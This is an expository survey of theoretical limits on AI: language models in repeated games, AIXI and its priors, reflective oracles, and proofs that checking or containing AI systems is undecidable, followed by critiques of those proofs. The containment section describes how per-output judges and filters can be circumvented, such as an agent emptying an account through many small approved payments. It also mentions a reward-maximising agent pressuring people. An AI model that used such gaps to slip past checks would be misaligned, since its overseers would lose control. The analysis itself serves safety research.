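People can learn something about a machine's strategy without reading its code. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 language models played 38 games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Backward induction again predicts defection from the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. An opponent who knew this should defect in round nine at the latest.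 Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated.

Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Among OpenAI's small models, the overall cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

### Dropping one assumption

Ismail's preprint explains why a superhuman machine becomes possible if any of the other three assumptions fails. Without access, the person has to guess the machine's plan. Suppose they guess that the machine will never stop, so they plan to stop only at decision 10 when moving second and not at all when moving first. If the machine instead stops at its last decision in both roles, it earns 22 and the person earns 18. Without rationality, the person may know the machine's plan and still respond badly. A machine that could simulate the person's brain might stop one step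 before they do.

The role of the unpredictability assumption is less clear. A person who always chooses the best response to a strategy they have read is often easy to predict, and the randomising machine above succeeds because its designer can work out what a rational person will do. If a machine changed its plan after predicting the person's move, the person would no longer be responding to its real strategy, so the assumption of access would also fail.

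Ismail defends the assumption by citing his own result that rational players cannot in general all predict one another correctly. *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (Ismail, 2022) gives the example of two people who want to meet but prefer different places. Someone who is sure that the other will predict their choice correctly goes to their own favourite place and expects the other to follow. If both reason like this, they miss each other. However, this argument treats each player as a Stackelberg leader. By the usual definition of rationality, both players in any Nash equilibrium are rational and predict each other correctly.

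### When both sides can read each other

In Ismail's model, only the person can read the opponent. Klimenko and Klimenko (2020), in *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments*, instead study contests in which both sides have the same information. Two learning algorithms receive each other's source code, and each produces a program to play a game that ends in a win for one side or a draw. They ask whether any learning algorithm could be a *universal winner*, one that defeats every possible opponent.

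In games like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to some other strategy, no program can be a universal winner, meaning one that reads any opponent's code and produces a program that beats the one the opponent produces. Suppose W were a universal winner. An opponent could run W on the opponent's own code, see which program W will produce, and then produce one that beats it. W cannot avoid this by running forever, because a universal winner must always finish. Cycles in which each strategy loses to the next also occur among chess programs. In one 2021 ranking, Stockfish came out ahead against Fat Fritz, Fat Fritz against Houdini, and Houdini against Stockfish.

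The impossibility of a universal winner gives another proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If some program could always determine whether another program halts, a player W could use it to check whether its opponent ever finishes. If the opponent never finishes, W demonstrates this and wins. Otherwise, W runs the opponent to get its program and produces one that beats it. W would then be a universal winner, which is impossible.

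No algorithm beats every opponent, even in a game where one side has a strategy that does. The algorithm's opponent can start a computation that never ends but that nobody can prove will never end. The opponent doesn't win, but the contest stays undecided.

A machine could beat every human without being a universal winner, because a universal winner has to defeat every algorithm that anyone could write, with practically unlimited computing power for learning. A player can also get some protection by picking rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, which breaks even on average against anyone, though Klimenko and Klimenko point out that this is far from always winning. They also note that when only one side can see the other's program, that side has a very large advantage. Ismail gives this advantage to the person. If the machine had it instead, the same argument would show that the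 person could not be the better player.

### Protecting brains and publishing code

Ismail's preprint recommends that governments strictly regulate the digital cloning of human brains and prohibit a superhuman AI's access to them, and that AI research be widely, if not publicly, accessible. The abstract of the 2024 article contains no recommendations. In King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), Ismail leaves policy-makers to decide how far a superhuman system would be in society's interest.

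The theorem gives these proposals little support. Following them would not stop anyone from building a powerful AI system. At most, the system would fail to meet Ismail's definition, because a person could earn slightly more than it did in one game. It could still be better than any person at research, business or hacking.

People would still be predictable even if access to their brains were banned. Language models can already reproduce and predict how people cooperate in experimental games, according to *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), and they do so without a copy of anyone's brain.

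Publishing AI research would help people test how a system behaves before they rely on it. But it would give the same information to rival developers, criminals and other AI systems, so the person would lose the one-sided advantage that the theorem assumes. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the systems can do and who would use them, which the centipede game does not model.

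## The universal agent AIXI and opponents that no program can predict

A player who has read an opponent's program knows what the opponent will do, but most players have to learn it by watching. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns by considering every program that could be producing what it observes. Hutter argued in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) that AIXI is the "most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Later results show how heavily this claim depends on the agent's prior, and why two such agents can't simply learn to predict each other.

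AIXI sends out actions and receives observations and rewards from an environment. Any people it interacts with are part of that environment, so there is no separate human player.

### The formula

At step t, AIXI takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. It chooses the action by this rule:

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_{p : U(p, a₁…a_m) = e₁…e_m} 2^(−|p|)

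- m is the last step that counts. Other versions have no last step and discount later rewards instead.
- U is a universal Turing machine, a fixed computer that can run any program.
- p is a program for U that describes an environment, by reading the agent's actions and producing percepts.
- |p| is the length of the program in bits, so 2^(−|p|) is its weight in the prior. Each extra bit halves the weight.
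- The last sum covers only programs that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far, followed by the possible future under consideration.
- The alternating max and Σ signs describe planning. The agent averages over what it might observe at each step and assumes that it will choose the best action afterwards.

Ray Solomonoff invented this way of weighting programs in the 1960s to predict sequences, and Hutter added the actions and rewards.

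Suppose an agent serves someone a drink each day and gets a reward of 1 for the right one. After five weekdays of rewards for tea, two programs still fit. The 10-bit program rewards tea every day, and the 12-bit program rewards coffee at weekends. (Real programs would be much longer.) The shorter program has four times the weight, so on Saturday the agent gives tea an 80% chance of being right. If tea then earns nothing, the shorter program no longer fits and drops out of the sum.

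AIXI is optimal in the sense that no policy has a higher expected reward under this prior. If some program describes the true environment, AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly. But the formula counts every reward equally, whether the person gave it because they liked the drink or because the agent pressured them.

No program can compute the formula exactly. Some programs in the sum run forever without producing their next percept, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can identify them. Hutter also describes a version with limits on time and program length. For each decision, it runs every program of up to l bits for t steps and picks the best output, which takes on the order of t·2^l steps. With l = 100, that is more than 10³⁰ programs. It also searches for formal proofs to determine which output is best. *Nonparametric General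 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a prior that prevents this version from taking any action.

### Priors that keep an agent from learning

A program that is short on one universal machine can be long on another, so the prior depends on the choice of machine U. This matters little for pure prediction, because changing U changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such bound holds for AIXI.

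A *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI stick to almost any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It gives a high probability to a trap, an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The trap has weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of environments has weight ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, the two predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights.

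With ε = 0.1, the agent gives the trap a probability of 10/11. Suppose its current policy earns 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another policy would earn 0.9 according to the ordinary mixture. The agent expects only 0.9/11, or about 0.08, from switching, so it stays. It keeps its current policy as long as the expected reward from that policy remains above 0.1. In a sequence prediction task, such an agent could get one bit in three right forever, although random guessing would get half right.

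Such priors are hard to exclude by requiring the machine U to be natural. With ε = 0.1, programs for the original machine need only 4 extra bits to run on the biased one. Leike and Hutter regard the biased machines as unnatural, but note that attempts to define a natural machine have failed.

Another bad prior makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares about only the first m steps. The prior's universal machine scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before passing them to the environment, so all actions have the same expected effect.

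Hutter had proved earlier that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose a rival did at least as well as policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

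Other standards of optimality have problems too.

| Standard | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | The highest expected reward there | The agent must know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimal | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Highest Legg–Hutter intelligence | The highest average reward over all environments, weighted by a prior | AIXI qualifies, but only under its own prior |
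| Strongly asymptotically optimal | Expected future reward approaches the best possible | No policy qualifies in all computable environments |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The same, but averaged over time | AIXI fails, but an agent that explores more can qualify |

Leike and Hutter doubt that even the last standard is a good one. An agent can meet it by getting trapped in a part of the environment where rewards are low whatever it does. To meet it, an agent may also have to try actions that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine.

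### An opponent that does the opposite

In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the sides are the same and the opponent wins if they differ, so the matcher has to predict the opponent.

Let P be any program that reads the opponent's earlier moves and always produces a guess about the next one. Let Q be an opponent that runs P on the same moves and then plays the side P did not guess. Q always finishes, because P does, and P is wrong in every round.

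For example, suppose P guesses the side that the opponent has played more often, and guesses heads if there is a tie. Q then plays tails, heads, tails, heads and so on, and P guesses wrong every time, even though a person watching would soon see the pattern. A better program could predict Q, but a different opponent, built the same way, would defeat that program. P can't solve the problem by running Q either, because P would run Q, which would run P, and neither would ever finish.

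As in rock-paper-scissors, P can break even by choosing at random, but then P no longer predicts its opponent, even one who always plays heads.

Solomonoff's predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes against each such Q, because a program generates Q's moves. No computable predictor can do this against every such Q, so a predictor that learns every computable sequence can't be computable. An opponent that did the opposite of what Solomonoff's predictor predicted would not be computable either, so it would not be among the programs the predictor considers.

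The same construction limits players who already know their opponent's program. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied an endlessly repeated game in which some computable strategies have no computable best response. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, by Nachbar and Zame, extended this kind of result to many games in which later payoffs count for less. The difficulty arises when the opponent can run arbitrary programs. If the opponent's strategy needs only a fixed, finite memory, some best response does too, and a Turing machine can find it.

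A simple game shows how a best response can exist without being computable. In round n, a player guesses whether the nth program on a list will output 0 or 1. Making a guess doesn't itself reduce the player's payoff. The opponent runs the programs a few more steps each round, and whenever one finishes and its output shows that a guess was wrong, the opponent withholds the player's payoff for one round. Guesses about programs that never finish don't matter, so a player who guesses right about all the others never loses a payoff.

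But for any computable player, the list includes a program that works out what the player will guess about it and outputs the other number, so the player is punished at least once. The loss may be tiny if later payoffs count for less. A program can then come close to a best response by storing the best moves for the first thousand rounds and playing anything afterwards. The proof shows that such a table of moves exists, but not how to fill it in.

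### Two learners outside each other's priors

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in a repeated game approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player is Bayesian and gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This positive probability is called the *grain of truth*, and enough evidence will raise it, however small it is at first.

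The condition holds in a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players consider only policies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Against any prior over these policies, the best policy is also of this kind, so each player's actual policy is among those the other considers. The players end up cooperating forever or defecting forever. Both outcomes are equilibria, although both players would prefer the first. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks the condition because the best policy may then be outside the set.

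Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why adding the missing policies doesn't fix this. Suppose player 1's best policy is not among those player 2 considers. If player 2 adds it, player 2's beliefs change, and its best policy may change to one that player 1 has not considered. If player 1 adds that policy, player 1's best policy may change again. The players need a set of policies that already contains the best policies for players with beliefs about that same set.

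The set of all computable policies does not have this property. AIXI considers every computable environment, but an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. Each agent is therefore missing from the other's prior, so the guarantee that each will learn to predict its environment no longer applies.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem with a *reflective oracle*. A program can query this oracle to find out whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must return yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, it may return a random answer. The given program may itself query the oracle.

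A program can query the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and in that case the oracle may randomise.

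If a program has some probability of running forever without giving an output, the oracle may assign that probability to either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved that an oracle can follow these rules consistently for all programs at once.

Leike and colleagues consider all the environments that programs with access to the oracle can generate. These include every computable environment, and environments that contain Bayesian agents with priors over the whole set. Programs with access to the oracle can also compute the optimal policies. To choose between actions A and B, an agent uses a program that outputs 1 with probability (value of A − value of B + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65 and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action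 is optimal. An ordinary program that estimates both values more and more accurately might never establish that they are equal.

If the agents know the game and each other's policies, some policies of this kind form a Nash equilibrium, even after moves that nobody makes. Learning to play an equilibrium is harder. Suppose that two Bayesian agents with dogmatic priors play matching pennies without knowing the game. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the opponent always plays heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always playing heads. The opponent could win every round by playing the opposite of the matcher's pattern. Both have a grain of truth, yet neither changes, because each expects any departure to lead to zero reward forever.

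*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks one environment at random according to its posterior, follows the best policy for it long enough to cover most of the rewards that count, and then picks again. The random choices make it explore. If every agent does this, then for every ε above zero, the probability that any given agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents don't initially know that other players exist. This result doesn't guarantee good responses to moves the players never observe.

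### Known games and earlier impossibility proofs

The 2016 paper also claimed that Bayesian agents approach equilibrium in known repeated games without extra exploration, but did not fully prove it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplies the proof. The players must know their own payoffs and see each other's actions, but they don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had supposed was necessary. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, even though a Bayesian player never needs to randomise.

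Nachbar proved that in many repeated games no set of policies can meet four conditions at once. Wyeth and colleagues avoid his result by dropping the condition that, roughly, every random policy must have a deterministic counterpart in the set. Their set contains a random policy that does the opposite of the t-th program in round t, so no deterministic program in the set can imitate it in every round.

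Foster and Young argued that after tiny random changes to the payoffs, two actions will almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players will not randomise and will fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their model does not allow such arbitrary changes. The oracle can also make two values exactly equal, because it has enough freedom in how it handles programs that never finish.

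All the players must use the same oracle, because different reflective oracles can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption seems especially strong for a person and an AI system, whose ways of reasoning may have little in common.

### Agents that are part of what they predict

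AIXI treats its own policy as outside the environment. Meulemans and colleagues instead define an agent that predicts a whole *universe*, which includes its own future actions as well as its percepts. The agent can then use what it learns about itself as evidence about other agents.

Suppose two copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent treats the other's choice as fixed, defecting always earns more. But if it is certain that its copy will choose as it does, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it assigns probability s to the copy choosing the same action, its expected payoff is 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) from defecting, so cooperating is better when s exceeds 5/7.

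This is *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* recommends defecting, because neither player's choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential answer for agents that are part of the world they predict. They also prove that a prior favouring short programs always links an agent's behaviour to its environment's. A universe in which two agents run the same 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The argument for cooperation is strongest between copies of one AI model, since a person usually has less reason to expect an AI system to make the same choice they do.

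Meulemans and colleagues give these agents a grain of truth by using either a reflective oracle or a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. A program can query the new oracle for the probability of the next bit under a mixture of all programs that can query it, including the program itself. The mixture leaves out the probability that programs never produce another bit, instead of assigning it arbitrarily. With this oracle, however, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

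With a grain of truth, such agents approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and nothing the agents observe contradicts those beliefs. The policies can still be bad. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent may keep following a bad policy because it wrongly expects disaster if it changes course, and it never discovers the mistake because it never tries anything else.

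### Right eventually, but nobody knows when

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, so the Thompson-sampling policies can be too. Limit-computable means that a program can produce guesses that approach the correct answer, but it can't determine how close any guess is.

The halting problem is limit-computable in this sense, even though it is undecidable. A procedure can run the program and answer "never" until it stops, then answer "stops" from then on. Its answer changes at most once and is right from some point on. But an answer of "never" may still change, however long the program has already run.

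The method for approximating the oracle works similarly. It proposes answers to the first k questions on a list, each a multiple of 2^(−k), and checks them by running the relevant programs for k steps. If the answers are consistent, it refines them and adds another question. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries other answers. It returns to each level only a finite number of times, so every answer eventually settles. The first ten questions alone have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, although the search need not try them all.

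An engineer could therefore write a program that improves its answer for as long as it runs, and could stop it at any time to get a provisional answer. The theorem gives no running time, no error bound and no test of whether an answer is final. By contrast, a program can calculate π to any accuracy the user chooses and can detect when it has reached that accuracy. Two agents that stop their searches at different points may also have different approximations of the oracle they are supposed to share.

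Meulemans and colleagues regard neural networks trained on records of agents that predict one another as a practical counterpart. Such a network predicts other agents without simulating their simulations of it, so it avoids the infinite loop. But its predictions can be wrong, and the convergence theorems for ideal agents do not cover it.

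## Whether any program can check that an AI is aligned

In matching pennies, an opponent can defeat any computable predictor by running it and doing the opposite. A similar argument limits what a program can determine about an AI system before people use it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people. The paper concluded that total containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on further assumptions, because developers need to check only the systems they intend to run.

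### From halting to harm

Suppose a program called Harm takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly outputs whether running R on D would harm people. It must do this without causing the harm itself.

To find out whether some program T ever stops on an input I, Alfonseca and colleagues write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
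2. Carry out an action that definitely harms people.

If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches that action, and T can't hurt anyone because it is isolated. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops, so giving its code to Harm would reveal whether T stops without anyone running HaltHarm. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem. That problem is undecidable, so Harm cannot exist.

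The proof uses almost nothing about harm, and would work equally well if the second step did something harmless. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, *Rice's theorem*, in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others don't. No program can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that a program q has the property and that a program that never outputs anything lacks it. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result and then behaves like q. If T stops, the new program computes what q computes, so it has the property. If T runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property.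 A perfect checker for the property would therefore reveal whether T stops. If a program that never outputs anything does have the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. A checker can easily tell whether a program is more than 100 lines long.

### What the proof leaves open

Undecidability is a property of an infinite set of questions. For one program and one input, the right answer is either "harmful" or "harmless", so a checker that always gives that answer is correct for that case. The hard part is knowing which answer is right, and the theorem doesn't show that nobody can find out.

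This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. It draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

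Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. CSER replies that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even a system that could run any program would choose which to run for a reason. People can also carry out any program step by step with pencil and paper, but that doesn't make them unpredictable in principle. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* still makes the stronger claim, using the halting problem to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

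Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A controller that blocks everything would prevent all harm but fail this definition, because it would also block harmless actions. The theorem rules out only perfect containment, not containment with false alarms. The Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, therefore overstates the result.

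### A checker that may answer "unknown"

A checker is *sound* if it never wrongly calls a program safe or unsafe, and *complete* if it always gives one of those two answers. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is sound, complete and certain to finish, but it allows sound checkers that sometimes stop without an answer.

Suppose a simple programming language has only one command that can delete files, and its programs take no input and cannot rewrite themselves. A checker for this language could follow three rules:

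- If the program doesn't contain the delete command, answer "safe".
- Otherwise, simulate the program for 1,000 steps. If it reaches the command, answer "unsafe". If it stops without reaching the command, answer "safe".
- If it is still running after 1,000 steps and hasn't reached the command, answer "unknown".

| Program | What it would really do | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Print "good morning" forever | Delete nothing | Safe |
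| Count to ten, then delete all files | Delete all files | Unsafe |
| Search for positive whole numbers x and y with x² = 2y², and delete all files if it finds them | Delete nothing, because no such numbers exist | Unknown |

The checker approves the "good morning" program at once, even though the program never stops. The number search is also safe, because the square root of 2 is irrational, but the checker can't verify this because its rules don't include that proof. Programmers could add the proof, but there would still be some other safe program that the improved checker couldn't verify.

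Any sound checker that always finishes must answer "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of the right answers for them would produce a perfect checker, which is impossible. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly concludes that no fixed sound verifier that relies on formal proofs can certify every case that complies with a policy.

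Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that in practice people would have to accept a small but positive error rate. Another option is to use a sound checker and run only the programs it marks as safe. People would then avoid running harmful programs but lose the use of some harmless ones. How much they lose depends on how often the checker returns "unknown" for programs they want.

Mathematicians have used such checkers on the busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues chose to show how hard checking is. The problem is to find the longest time a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. In 2021, there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that answer "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown", each specialised in one kind of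 endless behaviour. The collaboration behind the paper had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. It finished in July 2024 with a machine-checked proof that a five-state machine that stops can run for at most 47,176,870 steps.

That work succeeded in checking particular programs, but the machines were tiny and it took two years. One six-state machine, known by 2010, runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping.

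### Building systems that have to stop

Developers could build AI systems that are easy to check instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a finite set of components and operations that have proved properties, and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems guaranteed to have those properties, although no program could pick out every aligned system from the set of all programs. The paper also calls for every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

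The model includes a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2^L inputs and run the judge on each input and its output. Alignment, defined as producing an acceptable output for every input, is then decidable. But a 1,000-character prompt takes about 8,000 bits, which allows roughly 10^2,408 inputs, too many to test.

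A filter avoids this search. The system runs the network, shows the output to the judge, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default output. Every output the system releases is then acceptable to the judge, whatever the network computed.

The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), by Melo, Máximo and colleagues, acknowledges that making a system stop doesn't make it aligned, only easier to check. A guarantee can also be very narrow. In one of the paper's examples, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the number to lie between 0 and 1. The output is always a valid probability, but the network can still assign 99% to a picture of a dog.

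Guarantees can also fail when people combine components. A program that shows users their private files may be safe, and so may one that posts text on a public website, but connecting the two publishes the private files. A judge that checks each output without taking earlier ones into account has a similar weakness. If it approves any payment of up to €100, an AI agent can empty a €50,000 account with 500 payments.

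Some properties are undecidable even for programs that always stop. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs a program T for n steps, and outputs "bad" if T has stopped by then and "good" otherwise. This program stops for every n, and it outputs "bad" for some n exactly if T ever stops. A checker that could tell whether any always-stopping program ever outputs "bad", on inputs of every length, would therefore solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check works because it fixes the length of the input as well as requiring the program to stop.

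They point out that loops can undo the guarantee. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, which might never happen, so operators set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds a second loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop. They also suggest a reward that falls as the system keeps running, until continuing is never worthwhile. But that works only if the system really pursues this reward, which is the kind of fact a checker was supposed to establish.

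*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows how much depends on the limit. It studies very small neural networks, with only four units per layer, that run in a loop. Even estimating the network's worst output is hard:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty of estimating the worst output |
|---|---|
| The checker may take time polynomial in the number of steps | NP-hard |
| The checker may take time polynomial only in the number of digits of the limit | NEXP-hard |
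| No limit | Undecidable |

The middle case is so much harder because 30 binary digits are enough to write a limit of a billion steps. A counter makes an impossible check possible, but the check may still be far too large to carry out. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for systems with about 2^80 possible states, which a billion computers could check in about two weeks if each checked a billion states per second. By comparison, a system with one megabit of memory can have 2^1,000,000 states.

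### One finite computer, or all of them

Every real computer has finite memory, so someone could in principle check all its states. In June 2026 Gumbau Mezquita argued against relying on this, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem is about *finite structures*, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as the machines in a computer network and their connections. A program can check whether a logical sentence is true in one given finite structure by going through all the objects, but Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

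The proof again starts from a program T that may or may not stop. One can write a sentence that describes a complete run of T as a grid, with a row for each moment in time and a column for each memory cell. According to the sentence, the top row contains T's input, each later row follows from the one above by T's rules, and in some row T stops. If T stops after 100 steps, a grid with 101 rows satisfies the sentence, but if T never stops, no finite grid does. Proving that the sentence is false in every finite structure would therefore prove that T never stops.

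A checker could search larger and larger structures for a violation of a safety rule. It would eventually find one if one existed, but otherwise it would search forever without ever confirming that there was none.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a single finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, when the safety rule may use a powerful form of recursion. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10^44 positions, too many to search. Some rules are easier to check, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges. Gumbau Mezquita also states that some rules require exponential time if P and PSPACE differ, but that assumption rules out only polynomial time, and a running time between polynomial and exponential might be enough.

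These results are a reply to Melo and colleagues, but a developer rarely needs a guarantee for all finite computers. If a system can never use more than a fixed amount of memory, there are only finitely many configurations to check. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI system that modifies itself may move to a configuration nobody has checked. This objection is serious if there is no limit on what the system can become, but a limit makes the problem decidable again, though perhaps with too many configurations to check in practice.

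The paper also proves a theorem about self-modification. Suppose a rule for modifying programs makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. The theorem does not rule out a lasting certificate for a particular system that keeps changing its behaviour, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing can have one. For example, a program could learn one new word every day forever and still provably never send anything over the internet, because nothing it learns affects that restriction.

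Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a program can pass any finite set of tests and still behave badly on another input. The proof assumes that the checker only observes the program's behaviour on those tests. A checker that reads the code can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the file checker does when it finds no delete command. The paper extends its argument to debate and other methods in which AI systems supervise one another, because a supervisor powerful enough for the job would itself need checking. But the debate theorems are about whether a judge reaches the right answer to a question, which doesn't require certifying an AI system for every input.

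In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sort impossibility theorems into five groups by cause: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. They put Rice's theorem and the containment result under deduction, which covers limits on what anyone can prove with certainty. By the same scheme, Trakhtenbrot's theorem falls under deduction, the PSPACE result under intractability, and the failure of finite testing under induction. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. They list the uncontainability of AI as proved, but describe the evidence for its uncontrollability as less rigorous and applying "under degenerate conditions".

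### Trained networks and written rules

The objection that designers choose what they build is strongest for conventional software. Developers choose a neural network's structure and training data, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Each addition and multiplication in the network is easy to verify, and together they guarantee that the network stops, but not that its answers are acceptable.

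Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and would be unusable for a machine that takes the state of the world as its input. Results about trained networks support part of this. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) finds that certifying alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for networks without loops and undecidable for systems that can run any program. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports that even checking whether a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

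If "accepting" an input stands for producing a forbidden output, a checker must solve this problem to show that the output never occurs. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose shortest accepted input has a length doubly exponential in a size parameter. If that parameter is 10 and the constants are 1, the input is 2^1,024 symbols long, or about 10^308. No user could enter such an input, so a developer can limit the input length and safely ignore it. The inputs within the limit are still far too numerous to check one by one.

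These are all worst-case results, as Großmann (2026) emphasises in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, and they don't show that every network or every property is hard to check. Tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN can prove for some networks that every input in a given range leads to an allowed output. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tries to add machine-checked guarantees around a language model and lets the system abstain when it can't give one. One of its certificates limits how much small edits to a text can change the list of numbers that represents the text inside the system. Its required condition held for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs, but for only 20 to 30% of short queries designed to cause trouble. The certificate is sound in both cases, but it gives no guarantee for most of the queries for which people would want one.

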